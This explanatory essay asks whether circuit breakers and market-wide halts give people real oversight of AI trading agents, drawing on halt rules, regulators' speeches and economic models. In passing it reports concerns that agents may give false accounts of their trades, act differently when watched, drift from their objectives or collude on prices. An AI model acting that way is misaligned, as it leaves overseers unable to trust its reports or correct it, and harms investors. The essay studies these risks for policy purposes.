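# Do market pauses preserve human oversight when AI agents trade?

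## How trading is stopped, and what human oversight requires

Stock exchanges close at night and at weekends, and they stop trading during the day when prices move too far too fast. Both kinds of pause give people time to find out what is happening and decide what to do, which is one of the usual reasons for having them. This reasoning comes from markets in which people made the decisions, and it is less obvious that it holds when AI agents make them. AI agents are AI systems, usually with a large language model at their core, that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

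Suppose AI agents place most of the orders in US shares. One morning, between 10:40 and 10:46, the main share index drops to 7% below the previous day's close, and an automatic rule stops trading in every US share for 15 minutes. Staff at an exchange can see the orders sent to their own exchange, but not the reasons for them. A fund manager whose agent has sold heavily can read the agent's log, if it keeps a useful one, and may be able to switch the agent off. Regulators can call the exchanges and the largest firms. Small investors can read the news. The agents keep computing during the halt, and the halt itself does not change what they will do when trading resumes at 11:01.

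Those 15 minutes might steady prices, and they might also let people understand and change what the machines are doing. Evidence that a pause does one of these is poor evidence that it does the other.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, often with a worst acceptable price. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer will pay, the best offer is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and a trade happens when the two meet. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If buyers for 10,000 shares are waiting within a cent of the current price, a sale of 5,000 moves the price by no more than a cent. If those buyers want only 500 shares, the other 4,500 must sell at lower prices. Volatility is how widely prices swing over a given time. Low liquidity and high volatility can worsen each other, because traders who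 fear a swing withdraw their orders, and with fewer orders waiting, each sale moves the price further.

### The rules for stopping

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move by a set amount. The first version, from 1988, stopped trading for one hour when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points and for two hours when it fell by 400. *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* (2025), a guide from the US broker Schwab, gives this history and the current market-wide levels. The separate Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan covers individual US stocks. South Korea also has a market-wide rule, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports on one use of it.

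| Market | What triggers the halt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All US shares and options | S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| All US shares and options | The same index falls 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| All US shares and options | The same index falls 20%, at any time in the session | Rest of the day |
| One US share | Orders stay stuck at the edge of the share's price band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, with extensions |
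| South Korean shares in the KOSPI index | The index falls more than 8% from the previous close | 20 minutes |

An index that closed at 1,000 points meets the US thresholds at 930, 870 and 800. The two shorter halts, at 7% and 13%, can each happen only once a day, so after trading resumes from the 7% halt, the index can fall another 60 points before the next one. US exchanges last used the rule in March 2020, on four days. The Korean exchange has halted trading far more often. Its halt on 29 July 2026, during a sell-off in chipmakers' shares, was its eighth that year.

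The US market-wide rule counts only falls from the previous close, so it can miss large swings. In April 2025, a false post about US tariffs from an account with little more than 1,100 followers sent the S&P 500 from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, according to the Dutch markets regulator's *AI in Capital Markets* (AFM, 2026). Trillions of dollars in market value appeared and vanished before the White House denied the story. A 15-minute pause could have given people time to check the post, but the rule didn't trigger one because the index never fell 7% below its previous close.

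Single shares have a faster mechanism, created in response to the flash crash of May 2010. It blocks trades outside a price band set around the share's average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares of large companies priced above $3, the band extends 5% either side of that average, so a share averaging $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. For smaller companies' shares above $3, it extends 10%. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in width during the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

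When a share is falling and the best offer reaches the bottom of its band, the lowest price the rules allow, the share enters what the plan calls a limit state. If buyers take all the sell orders at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise the share's primary listing exchange declares a five-minute halt. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* points out that a stray order for a handful of shares cannot trigger this process. Most limit states never become halts, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) notes that more than 90% end in under five seconds. That is too little time for human oversight, so the mechanism mostly works by blocking bad prices without human involvement.

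Because the band moves with the average, it responds to the speed of a fall and hardly at all to its size. A share that falls 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly, stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never touches a 5% band. After half an hour it has lost roughly a quarter of its value without a halt.

Halts in single shares end with an auction. The primary listing exchange collects buy and sell orders and looks for one price at which the most shares can change hands. Other exchanges may not resume trading in the share before the primary exchange does. If the auction cannot produce a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends it and widens the range in steps. A halt in the last ten minutes of the day leads straight to the closing auction. The SEC wanted these rules to gather liquidity in one place and avoid repeated halts. A halt can therefore last longer than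 five minutes if the orders do not balance, but the exchange does not extend it to give people time to work out what went wrong.

In the same order, the SEC approved the exchanges' request for narrower price bands in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges' data suggested that the number of stocks hitting a limit state in that period might rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The SEC weighed preventing extreme volatility against letting prices adjust to news. It did not consider whether anyone could use the extra halts to understand the trading better.

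Exchanges also halt trading in a share before the company releases important news, so that investors can absorb it. According to Schwab, these may be the most common halts. They are also the halts most directly tied to something people need to learn.

Closures happen at scheduled times. The regular US session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., which leaves 17 and a half hours between one weekday session and the next, and more than 65 hours over a weekend. The weeknight gap is seventy times as long as a 15-minute halt. The daytime halts and price bands apply only during the regular session. Trading for 23 hours a day, five days a week (23/5 trading), relies on separate overnight price bands and shortens the weeknight closure to an hour.

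A kill switch cancels the orders of one trader or system and blocks new ones, while everyone else goes on trading. A halt stops all traders, including those whose systems are working properly, while a price band still allows trading within its limits. The term "kill switch" is sometimes used more broadly. In the speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised as a research question whether markets with AI agents need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market. The difference in scope matters for oversight because whoever uses a kill switch on one trader must first know which trader to stop, which a market-wide halt does not require.

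### Four conditions of oversight

Human oversight means that people can see what automated traders do, understand it, and change or stop it in time. In its review *AI in Trading* (2026), the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, says that the people answerable for a trading system need alerts and measurements of its output, management information, and both manual and automatic ways to intervene, all soon enough to act on. The FMSB also wants every AI model to have a named human owner. These requirements rest on four conditions that oversight needs together: information, time, authority, and a means of acting that works.

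Information is the hardest to secure. A person has to know what the system is doing and enough about why to judge whether it has gone wrong. The FMSB expects practical limits on explaining how complex models work internally, and advises firms to put more effort into watching outputs. That is sensible for catching errors, but it can leave a supervisor during a halt with a list of sales and no idea whether they were a mistake. Many firms also run systems they did not build. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 53% of the AI systems firms rated most important came from outside suppliers. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report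 that relays the Financial Times's account of the survey.

Authority is the right to stop or change the system without waiting for someone who cannot be reached. The AFM proposes that every agent able to send or cancel orders should have a person or firm on record as its sponsor, and that any agents it creates should inherit its regulatory status. This would identify who is responsible for the agent, but not who is at the desk to oversee it. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, a senior manager wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager. In a 15-minute halt, that risk manager would have less than two minutes for each agent.

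The controls people use to intervene must work when needed and should not depend on the system that has failed. Trading firms already have such controls. The FMSB explains that firms check each order against limits on price, order size and total position before it reaches the market, and that these checks run outside the AI model. They limit the damage even when nobody understands the model. The FMSB is confident in these controls because they are separate from the model, and it concedes that its assessment would change if firms put AI into the controls themselves.

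A trading halt gives people time to intervene, but they also need to know what is wrong, have the authority to act, and have controls that work. In an imaginary example, a fund's agent starts selling bank shares at 10:41 because of a forged press release about a large bank, and a 15-minute halt begins at 10:46. The fund's risk manager can see the sales and the agent's explanation that it is responding to news, but not that the news is false. Only the head of trading may shut the agent down, and the head of trading is on a flight. A deputy finally agrees to act at 10:58. The kill switch cancels the agent's orders at one broker but misses those at a second, which the fund connected last month. When the halt ends at 11:01, the agent starts selling again.

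Prices may still recover. Pension funds elsewhere might think the shares are cheap and send large buy orders to the reopening auctions, so that the market opens higher and stays there. The halt would then have steadied prices without any oversight, while the agent was still relying on a forgery.

If the risk manager instead has a direct line to the bank, the right to act alone, and a switch that reaches every broker, the manager can expose the forgery and stop the agent by 10:49. Oversight then succeeds, but thousands of other investors may have spent the same quarter of an hour deciding to hold cash, and the market may reopen lower. This manager also didn't strictly need the halt, and could have stopped the agent at 10:44 while everyone else kept trading. Stopping the whole market helps oversight when the fault would otherwise do its damage before people could find it, and when those people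 can act on what they find.

### Trading algorithms and AI agents

Machines have placed most of the orders in many markets for years. They are mostly trading algorithms, which are programs that place orders by rules or a fitted model set in advance. A standard example breaks a large order into small pieces and spreads them over the day in proportion to trading volume. Firms have added AI to such programs without changing how they basically work. In the FMSB's account, a model might forecast the day's prices and volumes while ordinary code still decides how to split the order and when to send each piece. The AFM reported in 2023 that machine learning in algorithmic trading was widespread. Where firms use large language models, they tend to use them to turn news and analysts' reports into a signal for other models. Large language models are usually several steps removed from sending orders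 to the exchange because they are too slow.

An AI agent starts from a goal. If told to reduce a fund's holdings in chipmakers by Friday at low cost, it might read the news, choose what to sell, write its own code, place orders, look at the results and revise the plan. In 15 minutes, an engineer can read an algorithm's rule, run it on the morning's data and make a fair guess at what it will do when trading resumes. An agent is harder to predict because it may read about the halt and change its plan while the engineer is still reading the previous one.

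The boundary between the two is blurred. The FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two corporate bond dealers use systems that learn from their own trades and adjust their prices with little human input. One of these systems might treat a price fall caused by its own selling as a signal to sell more. The FMSB calls the systems agents, although they need not contain a language model, and considers their risks the same in kind as those of any highly automated strategy. That comparison holds for selling spirals, which algorithms can also produce. It holds less well for oversight, because the FMSB itself says that this much autonomy would make it hard to test such a system or judge whether its controls are reasonably designed.

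### How far agents trade today

AI agents do not currently dominate any major stock market. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. That statement is based on the FMSB review of February 2026, which found no fully autonomous AI in trading and no known use of generative AI to trade directly. The FMSB drew on conversations with its member firms, which have some interest in describing their controls as adequate. Two months later, the AFM, a regulator with no such interest, similarly wrote that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

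Newer figures are consistent with this. The Bank of England's survey, published on 26 October 2026, found that 86% of UK financial firms use AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), up from 75% in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Agents have also spread fast, but with limited autonomy. About 80% of firms have deployed them, 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year, 凤凰网 reports. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The survey's answers are self-reported, and only about 100 regulated firms completed all of it, so the 2% may represent a couple of firms. It also excludes private individuals who run an agent through a brokerage account.

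Traders agree with the survey, though their view may be biased because they are discussing their own jobs. Those who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, an article from November, do not expect agentic traders soon, and they point to the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. A week later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in another survey had generative AI in production.

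The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported much higher figures in June. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The 2% and 93% figures can hardly measure the same thing. A program that sorts customer emails without asking permission presumably counts as autonomous in one survey but falls well short of high autonomy in the other. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that the industry has no clear definition of an agent and that readers should treat claims of adoption with caution. None of these figures measures the share of orders that comes from agents, which would matter most in a halt.

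A market dominated by AI agents is therefore hypothetical but plausible, and most evidence from real halts concerns people and trading algorithms. Breeden told the same audience that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent is unlikely to be realistic. If people no longer approve each trade, they have to control agents by setting limits beforehand and by being able to interrupt them. A pause in trading is one of the few interruptions that reach every agent in the market at once.

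## The case that pauses protect human judgement

The argument for interrupting every trader at once predates AI agents and comes from the crash of Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in one session. Some of the selling came from pension funds and other big investors using portfolio insurance, a strategy with a formula for selling more shares, or more futures on a share index, the further prices fell. (An index future is a contract whose value follows the index, and selling one is a quick way to cut exposure to shares.) The formula could limit one fund's losses as long as somebody else was willing to buy. By October 1987, funds holding at least $60 billion of shares were using some version of the strategy.

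President Reagan asked a task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to investigate the crash. In January 1988, the task force estimated that by the Friday before the crash, prices had fallen far enough for the formulas to require at least $12 billion of sales. The funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the rest would come on Monday, and some sold first. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this explains. Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that prices had fallen all over the world in October 1987, including in countries where portfolio insurance was rare.

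### What the Brady task force wanted from a halt

The task force recommended circuit breakers partly to give people time to check credit. Investors in futures put down margin, a deposit against losses, and must add to it when prices move against them. On 20 October, two large brokers waited hours for about $1.5 billion due on futures positions, and rumours spread that major firms might fail. A bank that cannot tell which of its customers are solvent may stop lending to all of them, including those who want to buy. A halt gives the payments time to arrive. This reason largely still applies when AI agents trade, because the cash has to come from a bank however quickly an agent calculates the margin call.

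The task force also wanted time to find buyers, which is the part of the 1988 case that depends most directly on human judgement. Value buyers, who buy when a price looks low compared with a company's prospects, rarely watch the market minute by minute. A pension fund may need a phone call or a meeting before it commits $200 million. During a halt, the exchange can publish the imbalance, say two million shares for sale against half a million wanted, and those investors can decide whether to buy.

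Another aim was to change how investors planned their trades before any crisis. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could always sell quickly at close to the current price, and the task force wanted to make clear that this was false. An investor who knows that trading stops after a set fall can't sensibly plan on selling $10 billion of shares in an afternoon. Nor can a firm sensibly write such a plan into an AI agent's instructions, provided it tests the agent against halts. But an agent that allows for a halt may sell earlier to get ahead of it, which is one way the magnet effect can arise (the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold as they near it).

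The task force told people who disliked any trading halt that markets stop anyway. On 20 October, trading stopped in many large shares because sellers could find no buyers, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended its S&P 500 futures for about 50 minutes. Nobody knew beforehand when these stops would come or how long they would last. The task force preferred halts with published rules that covered shares and futures together.

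### Why buyers stay away

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, economists who had worked for the task force, turned the point about buyers into a model in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). The model starts with a wave of selling unrelated to the companies' prospects. Dealers who trade for short-term profit buy the first shares sold, but they have limited capital and soon want to pass the shares on, so the market needs value buyers.

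In a normal market, a value buyer who sees a price of $92 pays about $92. In a crash, orders queue and prices move before they are filled, so an order sent at $92 might fill at $86 or $98. Greenwald and Stein call this transactional risk. A cautious buyer responds by ordering less or staying away. The remaining buyers then each have to absorb more shares, which they will do only at a lower price. The price can end up well below what each of them thinks the shares are worth.

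A halt removes this risk if it ends in an auction, because all trades happen at one price and nobody pays more than they offered.

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows the size of the effect. Ten buyers must absorb 10,000 shares. They think a share is worth $100, but they are unsure of this, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of $3. While trading is continuous, they are also unsure of the price at which their orders will fill, with a standard deviation of $4. Each buyer wants a discount that grows with the number of shares bought and with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

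discount = 0.4 × thousands of shares per buyer × (variance of value + variance of fill price)

In continuous trading, the discount is 0.4 × 1 × (9 + 16), or $10, and the average price is $90. In an auction, the second variance (16) disappears, so the discount shrinks to $3.60 and the price rises to $96.40.

| Situation | Uncertainty about value | Uncertainty about fill price | Shares per buyer | Price |
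|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | $3 | $4 | 1,000 | $90.00 |
| Auction after a halt | $3 | none | 1,000 | $96.40 |
| The same, with ten more buyers | $3 | none | 500 | $98.20 |
| The same, with the original ten buyers less sure of value | $5 | none | 1,000 | $90.00 |

The last row shows how the benefit can disappear. If the halt frightens buyers or leaves them guessing about its cause, they may become so unsure of the share's value that the auction price is no better than the price without a halt. In the model, the benefit therefore depends on people learning something during the halt, or at least not becoming more confused.

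An ordinary limit order already lets buyers cap what they pay without a halt. But if a buyer leaves one in a falling market, faster traders can sell to it the moment bad news arrives, before the buyer can cancel. This risk would grow for human buyers if AI agents read the news first. In an auction, all the orders meet at the same moment, so being a second faster matters much less.

The buyers in the model need not be human. A program that buys shares also faces uncertainty about the price at which its order will fill, and if all the buyers were programs, the auction could take place a second after the halt began. Greenwald and Stein's argument supports holding an auction, but it supports waiting 15 minutes only if some of the money belongs to people who need that long to decide. If agents came to control most of the buying, the case for the wait would rest much more on oversight and credit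 checks.

### What the Bank of England has said about trading agents

Sarah Breeden connected circuit breakers with AI agents in a speech on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden's most immediate worry was cyber attacks, and only a few paragraphs of the speech covered trading. These warned of herding, in which agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a market already under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from their original goals or from the aims of public policy. Regulators would then have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do, as well as whether each firm uses its own models properly.

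The Bank is experimenting with simulations, alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets with agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

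The question about guardrails was apparently a recent addition. Three months earlier, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) had described the same simulations and given only the agents' objectives as an example of what might be changed. Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and said that financial firms did not yet use agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). A kill switch usually stops one trader or system, so his call offers only limited support for market-wide pauses.

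Breeden does not say what would trigger the new guardrail. US circuit breakers already stop the whole market after a 7% fall, whoever causes it. European exchanges, including London's, mostly halt single shares, so a market-wide rule would be a bigger change there. In the US, a guardrail for AI would add something only if it worked differently, for example by stopping trading at signs of faulty models, before prices had fallen 7%. But somebody would then have to diagnose the fault from outside within minutes, and a price trigger is attractive largely because nobody has to do that.

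The Bank of England returned to agents in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as its owner intended.

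The committee thinks firms currently make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, and it wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter reports that, among firms that answered the Bank's October survey in full, 46% had agents able to act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not measure how many firms let agents trade. Still, the 2% figure alone seems to understate how far firms have begun to delegate.

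### Testing the argument for AI agents

The case for market-wide pauses combines central bankers' concerns with the reasoning of 1988. AI agents act faster than people can follow, and when many agents share a model, an error can spread through the market just as fast. People may be unable to find the error in advance, but they can write a rule that stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. The rule works even if nobody understands how any agent reaches its decisions. Once trading has stopped, people can decide what to do next. A supporter would add that a pause is the only safeguard that still works when the more refined ones have failed, because it doesn't rely on the firm, the model's supplier or the agent to report a problem.

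The claim about speed is sound even though AI agents built on language models are slower than the algorithms that have traded for years, because people can't keep up with the number of decisions the agents make. Suppose an agent takes 30 seconds to read the news and revise its plan. In six minutes it can do this 12 times, and 500 such agents can do it 6,000 times. A supervisor might manage to follow one of these agents. Regulators would struggle too. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that if the Bank of England spotted a concern, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That process could work for a risk that builds up over months, but it would be too slow for a six-minute crash.

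Shared errors are plausible, but there is less evidence for them. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said traders might rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, as reported in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* had warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. That warning was about lending, where mistakes take months to show, but the Bank also feared that AI could lead traders to act together in ways that make markets less stable. Neither warning includes a measure of how often agents would move together, which experiments with AI traders could investigate.

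The argument also assumes there is an error to find, and the Bank's November assessment casts doubt on this. Forty funds might each tell an agent to sell some shares whenever volatility doubles. Each instruction is sensible, but each sale raises volatility for the other 39 funds. A risk manager who examines one of these agents during a halt will find it doing what the fund asked. The halt still interrupts the spiral and gives buyers time to arrive, but no single firm has a fault to correct. Somebody would need to see all 40 instructions at once to change the outcome.

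The price trigger is the best part of the case because it works without information about the agents. It cannot become obsolete when firms replace one model with another, and a supplier cannot defeat it by keeping the model secret. But it misses every harm that leaves prices within the limits. Hall warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A circuit breaker may respond to the volatility, but if agents learned to collude by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, investors would lose a little on each trade and no halt would occur.

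The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if the market stops, people will decide what happens next. The 1987 crash came right after a weekend. Investors had had more than 65 hours to think, and many still sold on Monday. They may have judged correctly that others would sell. Time helps people decide, but their decisions can make the fall worse, and a closure that lets fear build up is no better for prices than a short halt.

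People also need accurate information about what the agents have done. In Sintra, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who deny things they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞, 2026). A risk manager who asks an agent why it sold may therefore get a false answer, and a 15-minute halt leaves little time to check it against the orders. The Financial Policy Committee added that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If they have to do this during the halt, they will spend much of it finding the right agent.

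### Does a pause put a human back in the loop?

Breeden said that having a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. This remark came at the end of the passage on payments and referred to shopping agents as well as trading agents. Breeden also said that regulators did not have autonomous agents in mind when they wrote the existing rules, and suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. Breeden did not say that market-wide pauses would provide them.

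Market pauses remove one obstacle to human oversight, because people don't have to approve thousands of separate orders and step in only when prices move far enough to trigger a halt. Such halts are rare in the US, and even South Korea's eight in the first seven months of 2026 were few enough for a firm to staff for and rehearse.

But a pause leaves people with all the review they skipped while the agents were trading. If an agent has taken 300 actions since the market opened, a supervisor with 15 minutes has three seconds for each. Breeden had already ruled out this kind of review as impossible, and a pause allows even less time for it. A supervisor can still compare the agent's total position with the fund's limits and choose whether to leave the agent running, cut its limits or switch it off. A market-wide pause is compatible with Breeden's remark if oversight means this kind of coarse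 decision, but not if supporters expect people to reconstruct and correct what each agent did.

Present US rules don't require a supervisor to make even the coarse decision. Trading resumes after the halt whether or not anyone has looked at the agents, so a supervisor who does nothing in effect approves them all. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has suggested that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A firm could treat a market-wide halt as one of those triggers and keep its agents switched off until a named person lets them trade again.

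That would ensure that somebody decides, but it could also keep buyers out of the auction. In the earlier example, suppose that five of the ten buyers are AI agents whose owners have not yet approved them when trading resumes. The other five must take 2,000 shares each, so the discount doubles from $3.60 to $7.20 and the price is $92.80 instead of $96.40. That is still better than the $90 without a halt. The price would fall further if most of the buyers were agents, so the rule that does most for oversight would lower prices most in the market where its supporters want it. Firms could reduce this effect by letting agents buy within tight limits while a person reviews their selling, though an agent that has misread the news can do damage by buying too.

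## The case that pauses provoke the selling they are meant to stop

Keeping buyers out of the reopening auction lowers prices after a halt. An older criticism of circuit breakers is that they can also provoke selling in the minutes before a halt. Traders know the rule and can see the price approaching the threshold, so someone who needs to sell that day may sell immediately, while it is still possible. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes the price to the threshold and triggers the halt.

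*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models this magnet effect. Its traders have to trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and can choose only when. A possible halt makes them trade earlier than they would like, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. Each order then moves the price further, so the circuit breaker can widen the price swings it is meant to limit.

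The model also covers a halt that stops both a main market and a smaller one linked to it. Traders who fear the halt move from the main market to the smaller one. Price swings and liquidity fall on the main market and rise on the smaller one. A regulator who watched only the main market would see calmer prices and might conclude that the rule had worked.

### A fund with an hour to sell

A hypothetical example shows how the rush to sell starts. An index closed yesterday at 1,000, so a 7% fall, to 930, triggers a halt. The index is now at 931. A fund must sell $100 million of shares within the hour to repay a loan. Selling evenly over the hour would cost it $200,000, because small orders barely move the price. Selling everything at once would cost $1 million. If a halt comes before the fund has finished, it expects to lose another $2 million from a lower reopening price and a late-payment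 penalty.

cost of waiting = $0.2 million + chance of a halt × $2 million

Waiting is cheaper than selling immediately as long as the chance of a halt is below 40%. The table shows that chance for an index that follows a random walk, with no tendency up or down, over a six-and-a-half-hour session.

| Index now | Chance of a halt within the hour if daily volatility is 3% | The same if daily volatility is 4.5% |
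|---|---|---|
| 970 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 950 | 7% | 23% |
| 940 | 36% | 54% |
| 931 | 93% | 95% |

At 931, waiting would cost the fund about $2 million on average, so it sells at once. But the halt is already nearly certain at that point, so a rush to sell hardly changes its probability. At 940, the fund waits if daily volatility is 3% and sells if it is 4.5%. Its selling then adds to the volatility that other funds see, which will push some of them past their own break-even points. The spiral can therefore start well above the threshold.

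The fund in this example has calculated correctly, and nobody is panicking. If the funds' combined selling causes the halt, they would all do better by waiting, but none can rely on the others to wait.

### Why investors who have borrowed sell first

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the rush without assuming that anyone has a deadline. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism with one stock, one trading day and two groups of investors. The stock makes a single payment at the end of the day, and until then everyone sees the same running estimate of that payment, which moves up and down at random.

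The groups disagree about where the estimate is heading. In the simplest version, one group is right about its average growth and the other expects less. The optimists borrow money to buy extra stock. The pessimists lend to them and sell the stock short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Each group has its own valuation, the price the stock would have if nobody else were in the market. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by how much of the total wealth each group owns:

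1 ÷ price = (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation) + (pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation)

An optimist with $1 of savings and $2 of debt holds $3 of stock, so a fall of a third would wipe out the savings. The optimist can avoid this by selling a little after each small fall while the market is open, but not once trading stops. The investors in the model accept no risk of ruin because their satisfaction depends on the logarithm of their final wealth, and the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The estimate could in principle fall any distance while the market is closed, so the optimists have to repay all their debt before the closure. The pessimists have to buy back the shares they sold short, since the estimate could also rise any distance.

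Both groups now hold stock with their own money and no debt. The optimists would like more but can't borrow to buy it. The price therefore has to be low enough for the pessimists to put all their savings into the stock willingly, even if they own only a small part of the total wealth:

price at the halt = the lower of the two valuations

In the draft's main example, the estimate has a daily volatility of 3%, and a breaker closes the market for the rest of the day once the price falls 5% below its opening level. Suppose the estimate stands at $100 a quarter of the way through the day. The optimists value the stock at about $100 and the pessimists at about $98.50. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price without a breaker is about $99.70. If the breaker closes the market at that moment, the price is $98.50, although the expected payment has not changed.

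Investors anticipate this drop. Before the halt, the price is still a weighted average, but each group now values the stock by what it expects the price to be when trading ends, whether at a halt or at the normal close. The pessimists' valuation counts for more as the price nears the threshold. A small fall in the estimate then raises volatility by lowering the price in two ways, both because the expected payment is lower and because a halt is more likely. Returns also become negatively skewed, meaning that sharp falls become more likely than equally sharp rises, because this double effect grows stronger as the price falls towards the threshold. Trading volume jumps as the optimists sell to pay off debt and the pessimists buy back shares.

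| | Without a breaker | With a breaker, threshold reached a quarter of the way through the day | With a breaker, threshold reached three-quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest daily volatility of the price | about 3.2% | 6% | 4.5% |
| Most the breaker lowers the price | – | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The effect is smaller later in the day because the closure is shorter and leaves less time for the groups' disagreement to matter. In a version of the model where the second group becomes more pessimistic as the estimate falls, the breaker makes days on which the highest and lowest prices are more than 6% apart rarer, but days with a gap of 4.5% to 6% more common. An exchange could therefore truthfully report that its breaker had made the widest daily price ranges rarer, even though prices had become more volatile within the day.

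The draft defines the magnet effect as the amount by which a breaker raises the chance that the price reaches its threshold within a given time, such as 10 or 30 minutes. The effect grows as the price approaches the threshold, then shrinks when the price is so close that it would almost certainly get there anyway. A regulator who chooses a threshold using prices from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will stop trading. China may have made this mistake with the 5% breaker it introduced in January 2016 and dropped within days.

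### What the result depends on

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on trading in S&P 500 futures and found broad support. The direction of the effects in the table is more certain than their size, though even the direction can change.

In the main example, the breaker closes the market for the rest of the day. The pessimists' lower expectations reduce their valuation by 1.5% over three-quarters of a day, but would reduce it by less than 0.1% over a 15-minute halt in a 390-minute US session. Chen and colleagues also consider a short halt followed by a full closure if the price falls further. The short halt lowers the price less, because investors will probably be able to trade again soon, although they still fear the full closure. The 6% figure is therefore a better guide to the US rule that ends trading after a 20% fall than to the 15-minute halts at 7% and 13%.

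The optimists in the example also borrow heavily. Under the draft's formula, they start the day with roughly $3 of stock for every $1 of their own money. Futures traders can borrow on that scale, but most people saving for retirement do not.

Changing the assumptions about ruin can reverse the result. In one variant, the estimate can fall only by a limited amount during a closure, so the optimists can safely keep some debt through the halt. If they own enough of the wealth, they can hold all the stock, and their higher valuation sets the price. When they start with 30% or 60% of the wealth, the breaker still lowers the price and raises volatility. When they start with 90%, the share behind the 6% figure, it raises the price and lowers volatility. Adding enough safe bonds to the economy can produce the same reversal, because investors can then hold different mixes of assets without borrowing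 from each other. The breaker's effect depends on whether the investors who value the stock most can afford to keep it through a halt.

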